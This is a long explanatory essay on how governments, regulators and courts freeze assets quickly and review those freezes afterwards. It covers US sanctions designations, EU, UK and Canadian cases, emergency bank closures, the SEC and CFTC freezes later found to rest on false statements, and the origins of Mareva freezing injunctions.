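OFAC investigators begin a designation by gathering material from American agencies, foreign governments, United Nations experts and public sources. They write it up in an evidentiary memorandum and attach the evidence as exhibits. According to Gordon, the memorandum contains details that identify the target, the legal authority for the sanction, background, the findings that satisfy the legal criteria, and any other damaging information. OFAC has no duty to look for material that favours the target.

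Other agencies then comment on the proposal, and lawyers check whether the file is legally sufficient (Chachko, 2019, *Due Process Is in the Details*). Once OFAC has approved the designation, it adds the name to its public list and publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It usually also issues a press release that gives brief reasons. List entries can include cryptocurrency addresses as well as names, birth dates and passport numbers.

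The block can bind people before it appears in the official journal. Under OFAC's Iraq sanctions rules, for example, it takes effect on actual or constructive notice, whichever comes first. Constructive notice means that the law treats everyone as knowing something because the government has published it. The block also covers any company at least half owned by a listed person, even if OFAC has never named the company.

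Banks then load the new entries into software that compares them with the names of their customers and the names on each payment. If the software finds a match, an employee checks whether it is the same person. If it is, the bank moves the money into a blocked, interest-bearing account. The bank must block the money as soon as the duty applies, but it has ten business days to report this to OFAC. People who merely share a listed person's name can use a separate procedure to get their money released.

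Screening works only if the name on the account leads back to the person on the list, so it can miss an account in the name of a cousin or an unlisted company. OFAC's *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property* (2024) sets out a more direct method, an order sent to the bank that holds a particular asset. OFAC can send one if it has information, perhaps from earlier bank reports, that a listed person has a hidden interest in the asset. It can also order a bank to hold one asset while OFAC investigates the owner, without blocking the owner's other assets.

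These orders need not appear in the Federal Register. OFAC may write to the people affected or have the bank tell its customer. This makes the order resemble the British account freezing order, except that OFAC can issue it without a magistrate. OFAC must still connect the asset with a person it has listed, is investigating or could list.

### Immediate effect, slow preparation

Sanctions take legal effect at once, but preparing the file behind a designation can take months or years. When the Treasury designated Samark Lopez Bello and a senior Venezuelan politician in February 2017, it described the action as the culmination of an investigation lasting several years. OFAC froze the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, in February 2004 and designated it seven months later.

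A third case, from Ohio, is documented in more detail. KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, gave humanitarian aid in the Middle East and elsewhere. Its founder set it up in 2002 after the government had shut down several similar charities, and its officers said they had asked the Treasury how to avoid funding terrorists. On 19 February 2006, OFAC blocked all the charity's property, including about $1 million in bank accounts, while investigating links to Hamas. Federal agents searched its office the same day and took its records.

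The rest of the timeline comes from *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (N.D. Ohio 2009). The charity's lawyer challenged the block in April 2006 and received no reply for more than a year. On 25 May 2007, 15 months after the freeze, OFAC announced a provisional decision to designate the charity. KindHearts replied with 28 pages of argument and 1,369 pages of evidence, which OFAC later said it had misplaced. OFAC also agreed to review whether it could declassify some of its own evidence, then reported no progress for 14 months. After KindHearts sued, the government said it could finish the review within 30 days.

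Such cases are not a representative sample, because targets who sue may have unusually long or bitter disputes. They also make the preparation look shorter than it was, since investigators must have been working on KindHearts before the freeze. But they do show that blocking pending investigation lets OFAC stop the money first and gather most of its evidence afterwards, so a slow investigation hurts the target.

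When a threat is moving fast, how quickly officials can designate a target therefore depends on whether they already know it. If they have a file ready, they can block money within hours. If they have never heard of the target, they must first find out who it is and what it has done, or rely on a block pending investigation.

### How much evidence OFAC needs

No statute sets a standard of proof for these designations. *The “Specially-Designated Global Terrorist” Designation Scheme and its Constitutional Flaws*, by the ACLU, quotes a Treasury official's 2010 testimony that the record must show "a reasonable basis" for concluding that the target meets the criteria. Gordon describes the test as reasonable cause to believe. Both standards are well below the preponderance of the evidence that the government needs to win a forfeiture case. OFAC can also use hearsay, newspaper articles and blog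 posts, and need not show them to anyone before it acts.

A listed person can ask OFAC to reconsider or can sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, a judge asks whether the decision was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence. The judge considers only the file OFAC used, some of which the challenger may never see, and does not decide afresh whether the accusation is true. In national security cases, courts have called the deference they owe the agency "extreme". Courts tend to examine constitutional claims more closely, but only people with substantial ties to the United States can bring them, and most people on the list have no such ties.

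The table compares five of the main cases. Holy Land, Zevallos and Lopez Bello went to the D.C. Circuit, and Al Haramain went to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. A trial judge in Ohio decided KindHearts.

| Case | What the listed party could see | What the court required |
|---|---|---|
| Holy Land Foundation (2003) | The unclassified file; judges read the classified evidence privately | Substantial evidence in the file, which could include hearsay |
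| KindHearts (2009) | After 15 months, 35 documents and a three-page summary of classified evidence | A warrant based on probable cause, notice of the charges and a meaningful chance to answer |
| Al Haramain (2012) | Part of the unclassified evidence, with no summary of the classified material | A warrant, adequate notice of the reasons, and a summary or similar substitute for classified evidence |
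| Zevallos (2015) | The unclassified evidence on which OFAC relied | That evidence and an opportunity to respond, both after the freeze |
| Lopez Bello (2024) | A redacted file, the blocking memorandum, public notices and a short unclassified summary | Nothing beyond what he had received |

None of the five decisions bars the government from freezing assets without warning. In the case of Fernando Zevallos, a Peruvian airline founder on the drug trafficking list, the D.C. Circuit said that notice before a freeze would probably cripple the law. The courts also agree that the government may rely on secret evidence. They differ mainly over how much the government must explain afterwards and whether it needs a warrant.

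The facts of *Lopez Bello* show what the D.C. Circuit considers enough. Lopez Bello was a Venezuelan and Italian citizen who did business in the United States and had lived in Florida. OFAC listed him as a front man for Tareck El Aissami, then Venezuela's executive vice president, on the same day it listed El Aissami as a major trafficker. The designation also blocked 13 companies and an aircraft. Lopez Bello argued that OFAC had to list El Aissami first, because until then he could not have known he was helping a designated trafficker.

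Henderson rejected this because the associates would have time to empty their accounts if OFAC had to list the principal first. She also found the explanation he received sufficient. In its summary, OFAC said that he had laundered drug money through the state oil company, organised cocaine routes, managed El Aissami's finances and bought news outlets for him. The summary was short and left out the sources, but he could tell from it what he had to rebut.

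Lopez Bello permanently lost some of his blocked property without a conviction or a forfeiture trial, even though OFAC never took title to it. People with court judgments against the Colombian rebel group FARC used OFAC's findings to collect some of the blocked assets. Lopez Bello had also become a fugitive from an American indictment, and the government was offering $5 million for information leading to his arrest.

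The Ohio court had been stricter with the government in *KindHearts*. It held that freezing the charity's assets was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so OFAC should have obtained a warrant. It also held that OFAC had given inadequate notice and had acted arbitrarily in restricting the charity's use of its own money for lawyers. OFAC had refused for more than two years to release any of the frozen funds for legal fees, then set limits of $7,000 per lawyer for each of the first two stages and $5,000 for an appeal.

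The Ninth Circuit also required a warrant in *Al Haramain*. But it upheld the designation because it concluded that the charity would have lost even if OFAC had explained itself properly. The trial court in *Lopez Bello* found no Fourth Amendment violation, and Lopez Bello did not raise that claim on appeal. The Supreme Court had not ruled directly on an IEEPA designation when Chachko wrote in 2019. The ACLU says there is no public sign that the Treasury has changed its procedures to meet the two rulings on warrants.

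The argument against advance notice is much weaker against a warrant requirement, because a judge can issue a warrant after hearing only the government, as in civil forfeiture, without alerting the target. The government would lose some time and would have to show probable cause, which could be difficult early in an investigation. The requirement would therefore mainly restrict blocks pending investigation, where OFAC's evidence is likely to be weakest. It would protect few foreigners, although the ACLU argues that it should extend to those with assets or substantial connections in the United States.

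### Getting off the list

A listed person can apply to OFAC for removal any number of times, arguing either that the original basis was wrong or that circumstances have changed. OFAC has no deadline for deciding. Gordon, drawing on experience of such cases, estimates that OFAC rejects about 90% of applications that dispute the original basis, and knows of none that has succeeded since 2017. The documents applicants receive often have nearly every line blacked out. Even when an application succeeds, OFAC can immediately list the person again for a different reason.

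Chachko is more favourable to the system, noting that OFAC says it removes hundreds of names each year and that it gave one prominent applicant a 20-page explanation of its refusal. Both accounts can be true. OFAC may remove a name because the person has died, cut ties with a listed group or benefited from a change in foreign policy. None of those removals requires OFAC to admit a mistake, so the total is weak evidence of how often the agency lists the wrong person or how readily it corrects an error.

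### The international rule: "without delay"

Other countries also freeze assets before explaining why, partly because the United Nations requires them to act fast. Under Security Council Resolution 1267 of 1999 and its successors, the Council keeps lists of people whose assets every member state must freeze. Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, also requires states to freeze the assets of terrorists whom the states themselves identify.

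Both kinds of freeze must take effect "without delay". For a United Nations listing, FATF's standards interpret this as ideally within a matter of hours. For a country's own listing, the period begins once the country has reasonable grounds to suspect or believe that the target is a terrorist or finances terrorism. The rule therefore doesn't limit how long a government may take to reach that view.

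A United Nations listing binds ordinary banks only through each country's own law, and the delay depends on how that law gives the listing force. Some countries adopt new entries automatically, so their banks must act as soon as the Security Council publishes a name. In others, a minister has to issue a separate order first, and the target may read about the listing before then.

### Europe after Kadi

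The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, showed the limits of automatic freezing in the European Union. The UN Security Council put him on its sanctions list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets to comply. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had never told him the reasons or given him a chance to answer them. The court left the freeze in force for up to three months to give the EU time to correct the procedure before he could move the money.

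The EU sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept him on its list. He sued again, and in 2013 the court ruled for him a second time. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis, and that none of the reasons given for listing Kadi had one. The Security Council had already removed him from its own list. An American trial court dismissed his challenge to his separate US designation.

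As Chachko describes the resulting law, EU officials must give notice, reasons and a hearing, and must have adequate evidence. They can give the notice and reasons when they make the listing, so they keep the advantage of surprise. They can withhold secret evidence, but must disclose a summary of it if the listing depends on it. EU courts have decided hundreds of sanctions cases and annulled dozens of listings on these grounds. They rarely question whether a sanction is too harsh or whether the listing criteria are lawful.

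EU law therefore differs from American law mainly in the later review. Both systems let the authorities freeze assets without warning on evidence that no judge has tested. EU courts are more willing to examine afterwards whether the facts are true, and a foreigner does not need special ties to Europe to invoke rights of defence. The disadvantage for governments is that a court may annul a listing based on intelligence they will not show even to judges.

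### Britain's urgent procedure and the Shvidler case

Under Britain's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, a minister can put someone on the sanctions list if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the person meets the criteria, for example by supporting or benefiting from the Russian government. The standard is the same as for an account freezing order, but the minister doesn't need a court's approval, and the freeze covers everything the person owns and has no two-year limit.

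After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, British ministers found even this too slow, because it required a file on each of several hundred people, many of whom the United States and the EU had already listed. In March 2022 Parliament passed an urgent procedure that lets a minister list someone whom the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia has already sanctioned, if the minister considers it in the public interest. The listing lapses after 56 days unless the minister certifies that the ordinary test is met. The minister can extend this period once, by another 56 days.

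The procedure lets Britain freeze assets based on another government's decision and gather its own evidence over the next 16 weeks. Like an American block pending investigation, the freeze comes before most of the local evidence-gathering, but unlike the American block it has a deadline. The procedure cannot be used against a target that no allied government has listed yet, and Britain will repeat any mistake the first government made.

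A person whom Britain has listed can ask the minister to reconsider and then go to court. The leading case concerns Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen. Ministers listed him in March 2022 because he was associated with the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich and had been a director of Evraz, a mining and steel company with large operations in Russia. By the time the case reached the UK Supreme Court, the main question was whether freezing all his assets was proportionate, meaning whether the likely benefit justified the damage to his rights.

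In July 2025 the court ruled against Shvidler by four votes to one. The majority held that judges must decide for themselves whether a freeze is proportionate, but should give ministers wide latitude because such decisions concern foreign policy and national security. Sanctions put pressure on Russia through their combined effect, so the government did not have to prove that freezing one man's money would change Russian policy. In the same judgment the court upheld the detention of a yacht in London whose owner was not on the sanctions list.

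Lord Leggatt dissented in Shvidler's case. He found the government's explanation of how the freeze would help too weak to justify such severe restrictions on a citizen who had done nothing unlawful. Ministers know more than judges about foreign policy, but in his view they still had to give convincing reasons. The majority's answer, that a freeze needs no measurable effect of its own, fits a policy that relies on the combined effect of many freezes. But it is hard to see what evidence any one person could bring against it, since showing that their own freeze has no measurable effect would not get them off the list.

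## Emergency powers of bank supervisors, market regulators and governments

Sanctions target a state, a group or a person, but the wartime law behind them also allowed President Roosevelt to close every bank in the United States at once. He took office on Saturday 4 March 1933, after a month of bank runs, and at 1:00 a.m. on Monday he suspended all banking transactions until the end of Thursday. Roosevelt (1933) justified this in *Proclamation 2039* by saying that people were withdrawing gold and currency to hoard, and that speculation abroad was draining the country's gold.

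Roosevelt could act within 36 hours because he had drafts that Treasury and Federal Reserve officials had written for his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, according to Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holiday of 1933*. As with the Iran freeze of 1979, officials did the slow preparation before the emergency order. When banks began to reopen on 13 March, depositors queued to put their cash back.

The bank holiday needed no evidence against anyone because it treated all depositors alike. Using one to stop a single person from moving money would be very costly, since it would restrict every other depositor too.

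### Closing a single bank

Supervisors now usually close one bank at a time. In the United States, the state or federal authority that licensed the bank takes possession of it and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The receiver runs what is left of the bank, collects the money it is owed and pays its creditors. No judge has to approve the closure first, and the authority can close a bank because of its financial condition even if nobody has broken the law.

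Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender popular with technology start-ups, shows how fast a regulator can take over a bank. Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that customers tried to withdraw $42 billion after the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Most of the requests came on Thursday 9 March 2023. The $42 billion was nearly a quarter of the $175.4 billion in deposits the bank held at the end of 2022. On Friday the California regulator took possession of the bank, citing "inadequate liquidity and solvency", according to PYMNTS's *State Regulator Closes Silicon Valley Bank and Appoints FDIC Receiver*. The Block's *Silicon Valley Bank closed by California regulator* (2023) reported the closure at 11:56 a.m. New York time, before 9 a.m. in California.

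Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and the FDIC (2023) promised that insured depositors would have their money by Monday morning. Customers with more than $250,000 faced an indefinite wait for part of the excess. The freeze on this uninsured money lasted a weekend. Two days after the closure, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved an exception for threats to the wider financial system, and the FDIC moved all the deposits to a new bank that it ran itself, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains.

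A closure stops the bank from paying out and gives the receiver control of the bank's own assets. It does not affect a customer's money at other banks or reverse completed transfers, and borrowers still have to repay their loans. It also does not distinguish between customers. A fraudster with $200,000 at Silicon Valley Bank would have regained access on Monday with everyone else, unless an investigator had obtained a separate order against the account.

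### How American regulators freeze a firm's money

Three American agencies regularly ask for more selective freezes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices investments such as shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices futures and some currency trading, and has sued a leaderless crypto organisation, Ooki DAO. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with consumer fraud. Unlike OFAC, all three must persuade a federal judge before the freeze takes effect, although the judge may hear only their side.

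Under the securities laws, judges must grant the SEC a temporary restraining order "upon a proper showing", but courts disagree about what that means. The SEC has relied on decisions, including one from the federal appeals court in New York, that require it to show only that it is likely to win and that the wrong is likely to be repeated. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Utah and neighbouring states, applies the ordinary four-part test to everyone. There, the SEC must show that it is likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that this harm outweighs the harm the order would do to the defendant, and that the order is in the public interest. Under the general rules of federal procedure, an order issued without notice to the defendant lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can renew it for good cause. To get such an order, the SEC's lawyer must explain in writing why the defendant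 should not be warned.

The Commodity Exchange Act generally forbids injunctions without notice, but makes an exception for orders that freeze assets, preserve records or appoint a temporary receiver. It sets no expiry date for these orders, so a freeze can last until the judge hears both sides. In the CFTC's case against My Forex Funds, the judge looked for a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if nobody answered it, and for good cause to believe the money might otherwise disappear.

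Under section 13(b) of the FTC's founding statute, a judge must weigh the interests on both sides and the agency's likelihood of winning before granting an order. The section provides for an order "after notice to the defendant", but courts have long granted the FTC short restraining orders without notice, under the same 14-day rule that applies to the SEC. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) does not allow the agency to recover money for consumers. Because a freeze is meant to preserve money for a later award, the FTC now generally also relies on section 19, which allows refunds only for breaches of particular consumer protection rules and statutes.

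Judges usually decide these applications within a few days. In the two cases below, the SEC waited two days for its order and the CFTC one. The CFTC had taken much longer to file, at least 80 days. Its investigators were working through My Forex Funds' bank records by 9 June 2023 and had drafted their main evidence by 7 July, but the agency did not file until 28 August.

### DEBT Box: a false statement at the hearing

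DEBT Box, a cryptocurrency business based in Utah, sold investors what it called node licences. The SEC alleged that it had defrauded them of nearly $50 million (Fortune, 2023). On 26 July 2023 the agency filed a sealed case against 18 people and companies, and against ten others that it did not accuse of fraud but believed held investors' money. It asked the court to freeze all their assets without warning. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), in which Chief Judge Robert Shelby examined how he had come to grant the request.

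At the hearing on 28 July, Shelby began by saying he was prepared to refuse the freeze. The SEC had argued for the lighter test and had not tried to prove irreparable harm. He let its lawyer make the missing arguments orally. After a short break, the lawyer said investigators had just reminded him that the defendants had closed around 33 more bank accounts in the previous 48 hours. Shelby took this as the most important sign that the money was leaving. He issued the freeze and appointed a receiver to take over the company.

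The order was for ten days. Shelby announced that he would renew it unless somebody objected, and he renewed it five times. Nobody objected until 12 September.

The evidence of flight later proved wrong, because no account had closed in those 48 hours or at any other time in July. The SEC's accountant could identify only 24 closed accounts in total, and banks, not the defendants, had closed at least half of them. The SEC had also told the court in writing that one defendant, iX Global, had closed its accounts in June and removed $720,000. In fact the bank had closed them, and the SEC's own records showed that iX Global had put the money in a credit union in Sandy, Utah.

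The SEC's other evidence was not much better. It quoted a promoter who said in a YouTube video that the business had moved to Abu Dhabi and would answer to the authorities there, "not the SEC", but he was replying to a viewer's question and his point was that Abu Dhabi had clearer rules. The last transfer to the Emirates that the SEC could show was in December 2022. The SEC had also accused the defendants of blocking its investigators from their social media pages, although it described its investigation as covert and had no evidence that they knew about it.

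Shelby lifted the freeze on 6 October, after 70 days. The SEC said it had not meant to mislead him. Its head of enforcement, Gurbir Grewal, apologised and ordered training for the staff involved. But in March 2024 Shelby found that the agency had acted in bad faith in both obtaining and defending the freeze, and called its conduct "a gross abuse of the power entrusted to it by Congress". He ordered it to pay the legal fees and receiver's costs that the freeze had caused. These came to $1.8 million, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *After ‘gross misuse of power,’ prosecutors must pay $1.8M* (2024).

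In May 2024 the judge dismissed the case at the SEC's request. The agency had said it wanted newly assigned lawyers to investigate properly. The judge refused to bar the SEC from suing again because he had no reason to think the lawsuit itself was in bad faith, and a permanent bar might have left the public unprotected if the accusations were true.

Shelby was a sceptical judge who applied a demanding test, and he still granted a freeze that he later said should never have been issued. The SEC made the decisive claim orally and at the last moment, when he could not check it. Insisting on documents would have exposed that claim, but not the one about iX Global, which was in the SEC's written application. Shelby would have had to find the contradiction himself among records for 29 bank accounts, whereas the defendants could have pointed to it immediately.

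### My Forex Funds: a tax payment described as a transfer to the owner

My Forex Funds charged customers to take part in an online currency trading programme. The CFTC sued the companies behind it and their owner, Murtuza Kazmi, on 28 August 2023, alleging fraud. The next day a federal judge in New Jersey froze all their corporate and personal assets and put the companies under a receiver.

A CFTC investigator supplied a sworn declaration with tables of the firm's bank transfers. One entry recorded C$31.5 million as a "Transfer to unidentified Kazmi Account". The transfer made up 97% of the money leaving the firm's account over the period, which suggested that the owner was emptying his company. The money had actually gone to the Canadian tax authority.

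The court appointed Jose Linares, a retired federal judge, to examine the CFTC's conduct. His *Report and Recommendation of the Special Master* (Linares, 2025) found that the Ontario Securities Commission, which was investigating the same firm, had discussed the transfers with the CFTC in June. The CFTC's trial lawyer admitted that a message that month had alerted him that the transfers might be tax payments. On 17 August, eleven days before the lawsuit, the Ontario regulator emailed the lawyer and the investigator to confirm that they were. The investigator replied the same day. The lawyer, who was on holiday, filed the email in a folder and later said he did not remember reading it.

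When the defendants asked the court in September to loosen the freeze, the CFTC cited the supposed transfer to Kazmi as a reason for the court to refuse. The defendants replied on 26 September that the bank had marked the payments with standard codes for Canadian corporate tax. The investigator asked whether he should correct his declaration, and the lawyer told him that the court already knew from the defendants' filing. On 31 October the CFTC wrote to the court to correct a different declaration, which had named the wrong website.

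At a hearing on 6 November, the investigator testified that he had learned about the tax payments after the filing. This was false. Eight days later Judge Zahid Quraishi found "scant particularized evidence" that the defendants meant to hide assets, reduced the freeze to about $12 million and dismissed the receiver. The original freeze had lasted 77 days, except on some funds that he had released on 26 October. The lawyer searched his email only after this ruling, and found the August message. He drafted a letter to the court, but his superiors chose to disclose the message in a footnote to a brief about the receiver's fees.

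The CFTC argued that its mistakes were unintentional and made no difference, because a firm that pays its taxes with customers' money is no better than one that sends the money to its owner. That might matter to whether customers deserved compensation, but it does not help show that Kazmi was about to hide his assets, which was the reason for freezing them without notice. Linares rejected the argument, found that the CFTC had acted in wilful bad faith, and recommended that the court end the case permanently.

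The court did so in May 2025. The CFTC placed five employees on administrative leave (Sikder, 2025, *In a Blow to the CFTC*) and had to pay $3.1 million in legal fees (Reuters, 2025). No court decided whether My Forex Funds had cheated its customers (Today's General Counsel, 2025, *Proprietary Trading Lawsuit Dismissal Left Regulatory Questions Unresolved*). Quraishi had found enough evidence of every violation to justify an injunction, so the customers may have lost a sound case because of the regulator's misconduct. Shelby had avoided that result in Utah by making the SEC pay but leaving it free to sue again.

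In both cases, the judges thought the evidence of lawbreaking was good enough at an early stage, but the evidence that the money was about to vanish failed. A regulator needs this second kind of evidence to justify acting without notice. It is also the kind the absent defendant can most easily rebut, since account holders generally know who closed their accounts and what their largest payments were for.

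Courts were slow to correct the freezes even after the defendants appeared. The court in the DEBT Box case lifted the freeze 24 days after the first objection. In the My Forex Funds case, the court released some funds after 37 days and reduced the freeze to about $12 million after 56. Two cases cannot show how often regulators mislead judges, and both were discovered because the defendants could afford to contest the freezes. A smaller firm whose money was all frozen might have settled before anyone checked the bank records.

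### Holds that need no court order

Financial intelligence units can act sooner than any of these agencies, because in many countries they can stop a payment without asking a judge. Britain's system works like the refusal of consent in the Guernsey case. When a bank suspects it is handling the proceeds of crime, it reports this to the National Crime Agency and asks for consent to pay. The bank may assume consent if the agency does not reply within seven working days, but a refusal in that time starts a 31-day moratorium, during which the bank still cannot safely pay.

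The customer may not learn why the bank is refusing to pay, because revealing that it has made a report can be a separate offence. Police are supposed to use the time to investigate and, if the suspicion holds up, to obtain an account freezing order or a similar order from a court.

A month was often too short for complicated cases, especially those with evidence abroad. Since 2017, judges have been able to extend the moratorium by up to 31 days at a time if investigators are working diligently and need longer. Extensions can total at most 186 days, so the moratorium can last up to 217 days after the refusal.

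The European Union has long required its members to let their financial intelligence units suspend suspicious transactions, but without a common time limit. Directive (EU) 2024/1640, part of a package of laws against money laundering, now sets one. It also requires members to let these units suspend the use of a whole account, which helps when investigators suspect the customer but do not know which payment will come next. Member states have until July 2027 to bring these rules into force, so in December 2026 they did not yet apply everywhere.

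| Hold | Who imposes it | Ordinary maximum |
|---|---|---|
| British wait for a reply | The bank, while the National Crime Agency considers the request | 7 working days |
| British moratorium after a refusal | National Crime Agency | 31 days |
| Extended British moratorium | A judge | A further 186 days |
| EU suspension of a transaction | National intelligence unit | 10 working days |
| EU suspension of an account | National intelligence unit | 5 working days |

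The EU periods are close to Italy's five business days and much shorter than the 85 days possible in Latvia. All these holds require only suspicion, not a named owner, but they depend on a bank or other firm noticing something and being able to stop the payment.

### Canada's emergency order, day by day

In February 2022 the Canadian government ordered financial firms to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order or a published list of names. A convoy of trucks had arrived in Ottawa on 28 January to oppose COVID-19 rules, including a vaccination requirement for drivers crossing the border. Hundreds of vehicles blocked the city centre, and other protesters blocked crossings into the United States. The government responded by using the Emergencies Act for the first time. Most dates below come from the Federal Court of Appeal's *Reasons for Judgment* (2026).

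| February 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 | The government declares a public order emergency |
| 15 | It issues the order on bank accounts, and police start to send information to financial firms |
| 16 | It asks the House of Commons to confirm the emergency |
| 17–21 | Police arrest 196 people in Ottawa and remove 115 vehicles |
| 21 | The House of Commons confirms the emergency, and police say they are working with banks on the frozen accounts |
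| 22 | By this date, police are telling financial firms that they no longer believe the people they named are taking part |
| 23 | The government revokes the emergency, which ends the order |

The order applied to any "designated person", meaning anyone directly or indirectly involved in the banned protests. That included people who travelled to them or gave money or goods to support them. Banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding sites had to stop dealing with designated persons' property, including cryptocurrency. They also had to keep checking whether any of their customers were designated persons, and report those who were to the police or the intelligence service.

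In practice, most of the names came from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. It passed on suspects' names from criminal investigations by the Ottawa and Ontario police, and details of vehicles parked in the city centre. The RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) described the people on the list as influencers in the protest and vehicle owners or drivers who would not leave, and denied that the force had ever provided a list of donors. When banks asked how to find other designated persons, the police suggested following the news, the internet and social media.

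The RCMP gave financial firms information on about 57 people and entities, and the firms froze about 257 accounts. Other totals differ because they count different things. A Finance Department official told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the industry had frozen about 280 financial products, including credit cards and lines of credit, worth about C$8 million. Of that, C$3.8 million came from a single payment company. The rest averages about C$15,000 per product, so the freeze left most of those affected unable to pay their bills rather than depriving them of large sums.

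Most of the freezes lasted about a week or less. A banking representative told Canada's House of Commons that banks acted quickly once the police withdrew the names, but that some accounts remained frozen because of separate court proceedings.

Police could already apply to a court to freeze accounts. Denis Beaudoin, who ran the RCMP's side of the operation, told a parliamentary committee that the one thing the emergency law gave police was the ability to share information with banks, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The order therefore saved time by removing the need for a judge's approval and the usual barriers to sharing information between police and banks.

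### What the Canadian courts decided

In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the government lacked sufficient legal grounds to declare the emergency. He also held that the account freezes breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, as JURIST (2024) reported. He criticised the government for, among other things, not requiring anyone to meet an objective standard before freezing an account.

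The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the lower court's result in January 2026 but disagreed with it about the freezes. It held that freezing an account is not in itself a seizure under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, because the relevant section protects privacy, not the enjoyment of property. This is nearly the opposite of the American ruling in *KindHearts*, which treated a freeze as a seizure that needed a warrant.

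The appeal judges objected instead to the sharing of information. The order required banks to give police private financial records that could serve as evidence of a crime, without a warrant or independent approval. A bank needed only "reason to believe" that a customer was involved, and the customer had no procedure for disputing the bank's conclusion. The judges said that the government could have required police to get a court's permission before using the records in prosecutions, and given banks a reliable source of names. The ruling therefore would not rule out a similar freeze in a genuine emergency if the government handled the information differently.

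Another possible objection was that the freezes violated the Canadian Bill of Rights, an older statute that protects property against seizure without due process of law. Two men whose accounts had been frozen were parties to the appeal, but they did not rely on the statute. The protesters who did rely on it had not had their accounts frozen and had no standing to sue, so the court declined to rule on the point.

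The government argued that it had to act urgently. Ottawa's police were outnumbered, and their chief had said there might be no policing solution. At a blockade in Alberta, police had found 14 guns and charged four people with conspiracy to murder. The government also argued that the freeze pressured people to leave without the use of force, and stopped applying to them once they left. It had not exempted joint accounts, because protesters could then have used a spouse's access to get round the order. A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in February 2023 that the situation met the legal threshold for an emergency. When Mosley ruled otherwise, the government complained that he was judging it with "20/20 hindsight", as meadowlakeNOW reported.

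Objectors replied that ordinary powers were working. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest of the blocked crossings, the day before the declaration. The head of the RCMP had written that police had not yet used every available tool, and the intelligence service had never assessed the protests as a threat to national security. According to National Magazine, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, one of the groups that sued, argued that a democracy needs courts to supervise such powers, though it did not endorse the blockades.

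The convoy lost momentum after the freezes began, but police were also arresting people and towing trucks that week, so it is hard to establish whether the freezes helped to end the protest. Beaudoin told Parliament that their effect was difficult to measure. In testimony on openparliament.ca, he added that officers had phoned a number of people before sending their names to the banks, and that many had said they would not leave. But police did not contact the suspects from the Ottawa and Ontario investigations in advance, so those people had no individual warning.

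On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal against the appeal court's ruling, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) sets deadlines for written arguments that run until May 2027, more than five years after the banks released most of the accounts.

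## Freezing injunctions: from the Mareva case to defendants nobody can name

Until 1975, an English creditor could do almost nothing to stop a debtor from moving money before trial. *The Mareva Injunction* (1983) explains that judges treated a defendant's assets as inviolable until judgment. They followed *Lister v Stubbs*, an 1890 case in which the Court of Appeal refused to freeze a man's property merely because he would probably be found to owe money.

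Two disputes over unpaid ship hire changed this within about a month. In *Nippon Yusen Kaisha v Karageorgis*, a shipping company could not find the people who had chartered its ship, but had evidence that they kept money at a London bank. A judge refused to stop them from taking the money abroad. On 22 May 1975 the Court of Appeal, led by Lord Denning, reversed that decision and granted an injunction without hearing from the charterers.

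The second case concerned a ship called the Mareva. Mr Justice Donaldson barred the charterers from moving money out of their London account, but only until 5 p.m. on 23 June. The shipowners appealed, and the court extended the freeze on the day it was due to expire (Denning, 1975, *Mareva Compania Naviera SA v International Bulkcarriers SA*). Lawyers named this type of order after the Mareva case, although the power was already a month old (Brick Court Chambers, *The Mareva at 50*, 2025). According to ICLR's *Mareva* (2025), only the applicants had lawyers at either appeal, so nobody argued against creating the power.

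Lord Denning set out guidelines in 1979 in *Third Chandris Shipping Corporation v Unimarine SA*. The claimant had to give grounds for believing that the defendant had assets in England and might remove them, and had to promise to pay damages if the injunction turned out to be unjustified. *The Big Freeze* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2024) reports that by then claimants were making about 20 applications a month and judges were granting almost all of them. Parliament confirmed the power in 1981. In 1986 Mr Justice Bingham lamented that there were hundreds of applications a year and that judges refused relatively few. By the end of the decade judges were freezing assets worldwide. English procedural rules have called the order a freezing injunction since 1999.

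### An urgent application in England

A claimant who has just discovered a fraud can ask for a freeze before starting a lawsuit. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, 2025) allow only a High Court judge or another specially authorised judge to grant one. The claimant's lawyers must file the application, the evidence and a draft order at least two hours before the hearing wherever possible. In an emergency they can bring only the draft order and file the rest by the next working day. The evidence must be sworn and must include the reasons for not warning the defendant.

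The judge considers whether the claimant has a good arguable case, whether there is a real risk that the defendant will dispose of assets without justification and leave a judgment unpaid, and whether a freeze would be just and convenient. The defendant must also have assets to freeze, according to a guide by the London barristers' chambers 2TG (2025). The requirement that the disposal be unjustified protects ordinary debtors. A company that is running out of money because it pays its staff and suppliers is not disposing of assets without justification, even if nothing will be left for the claimant.

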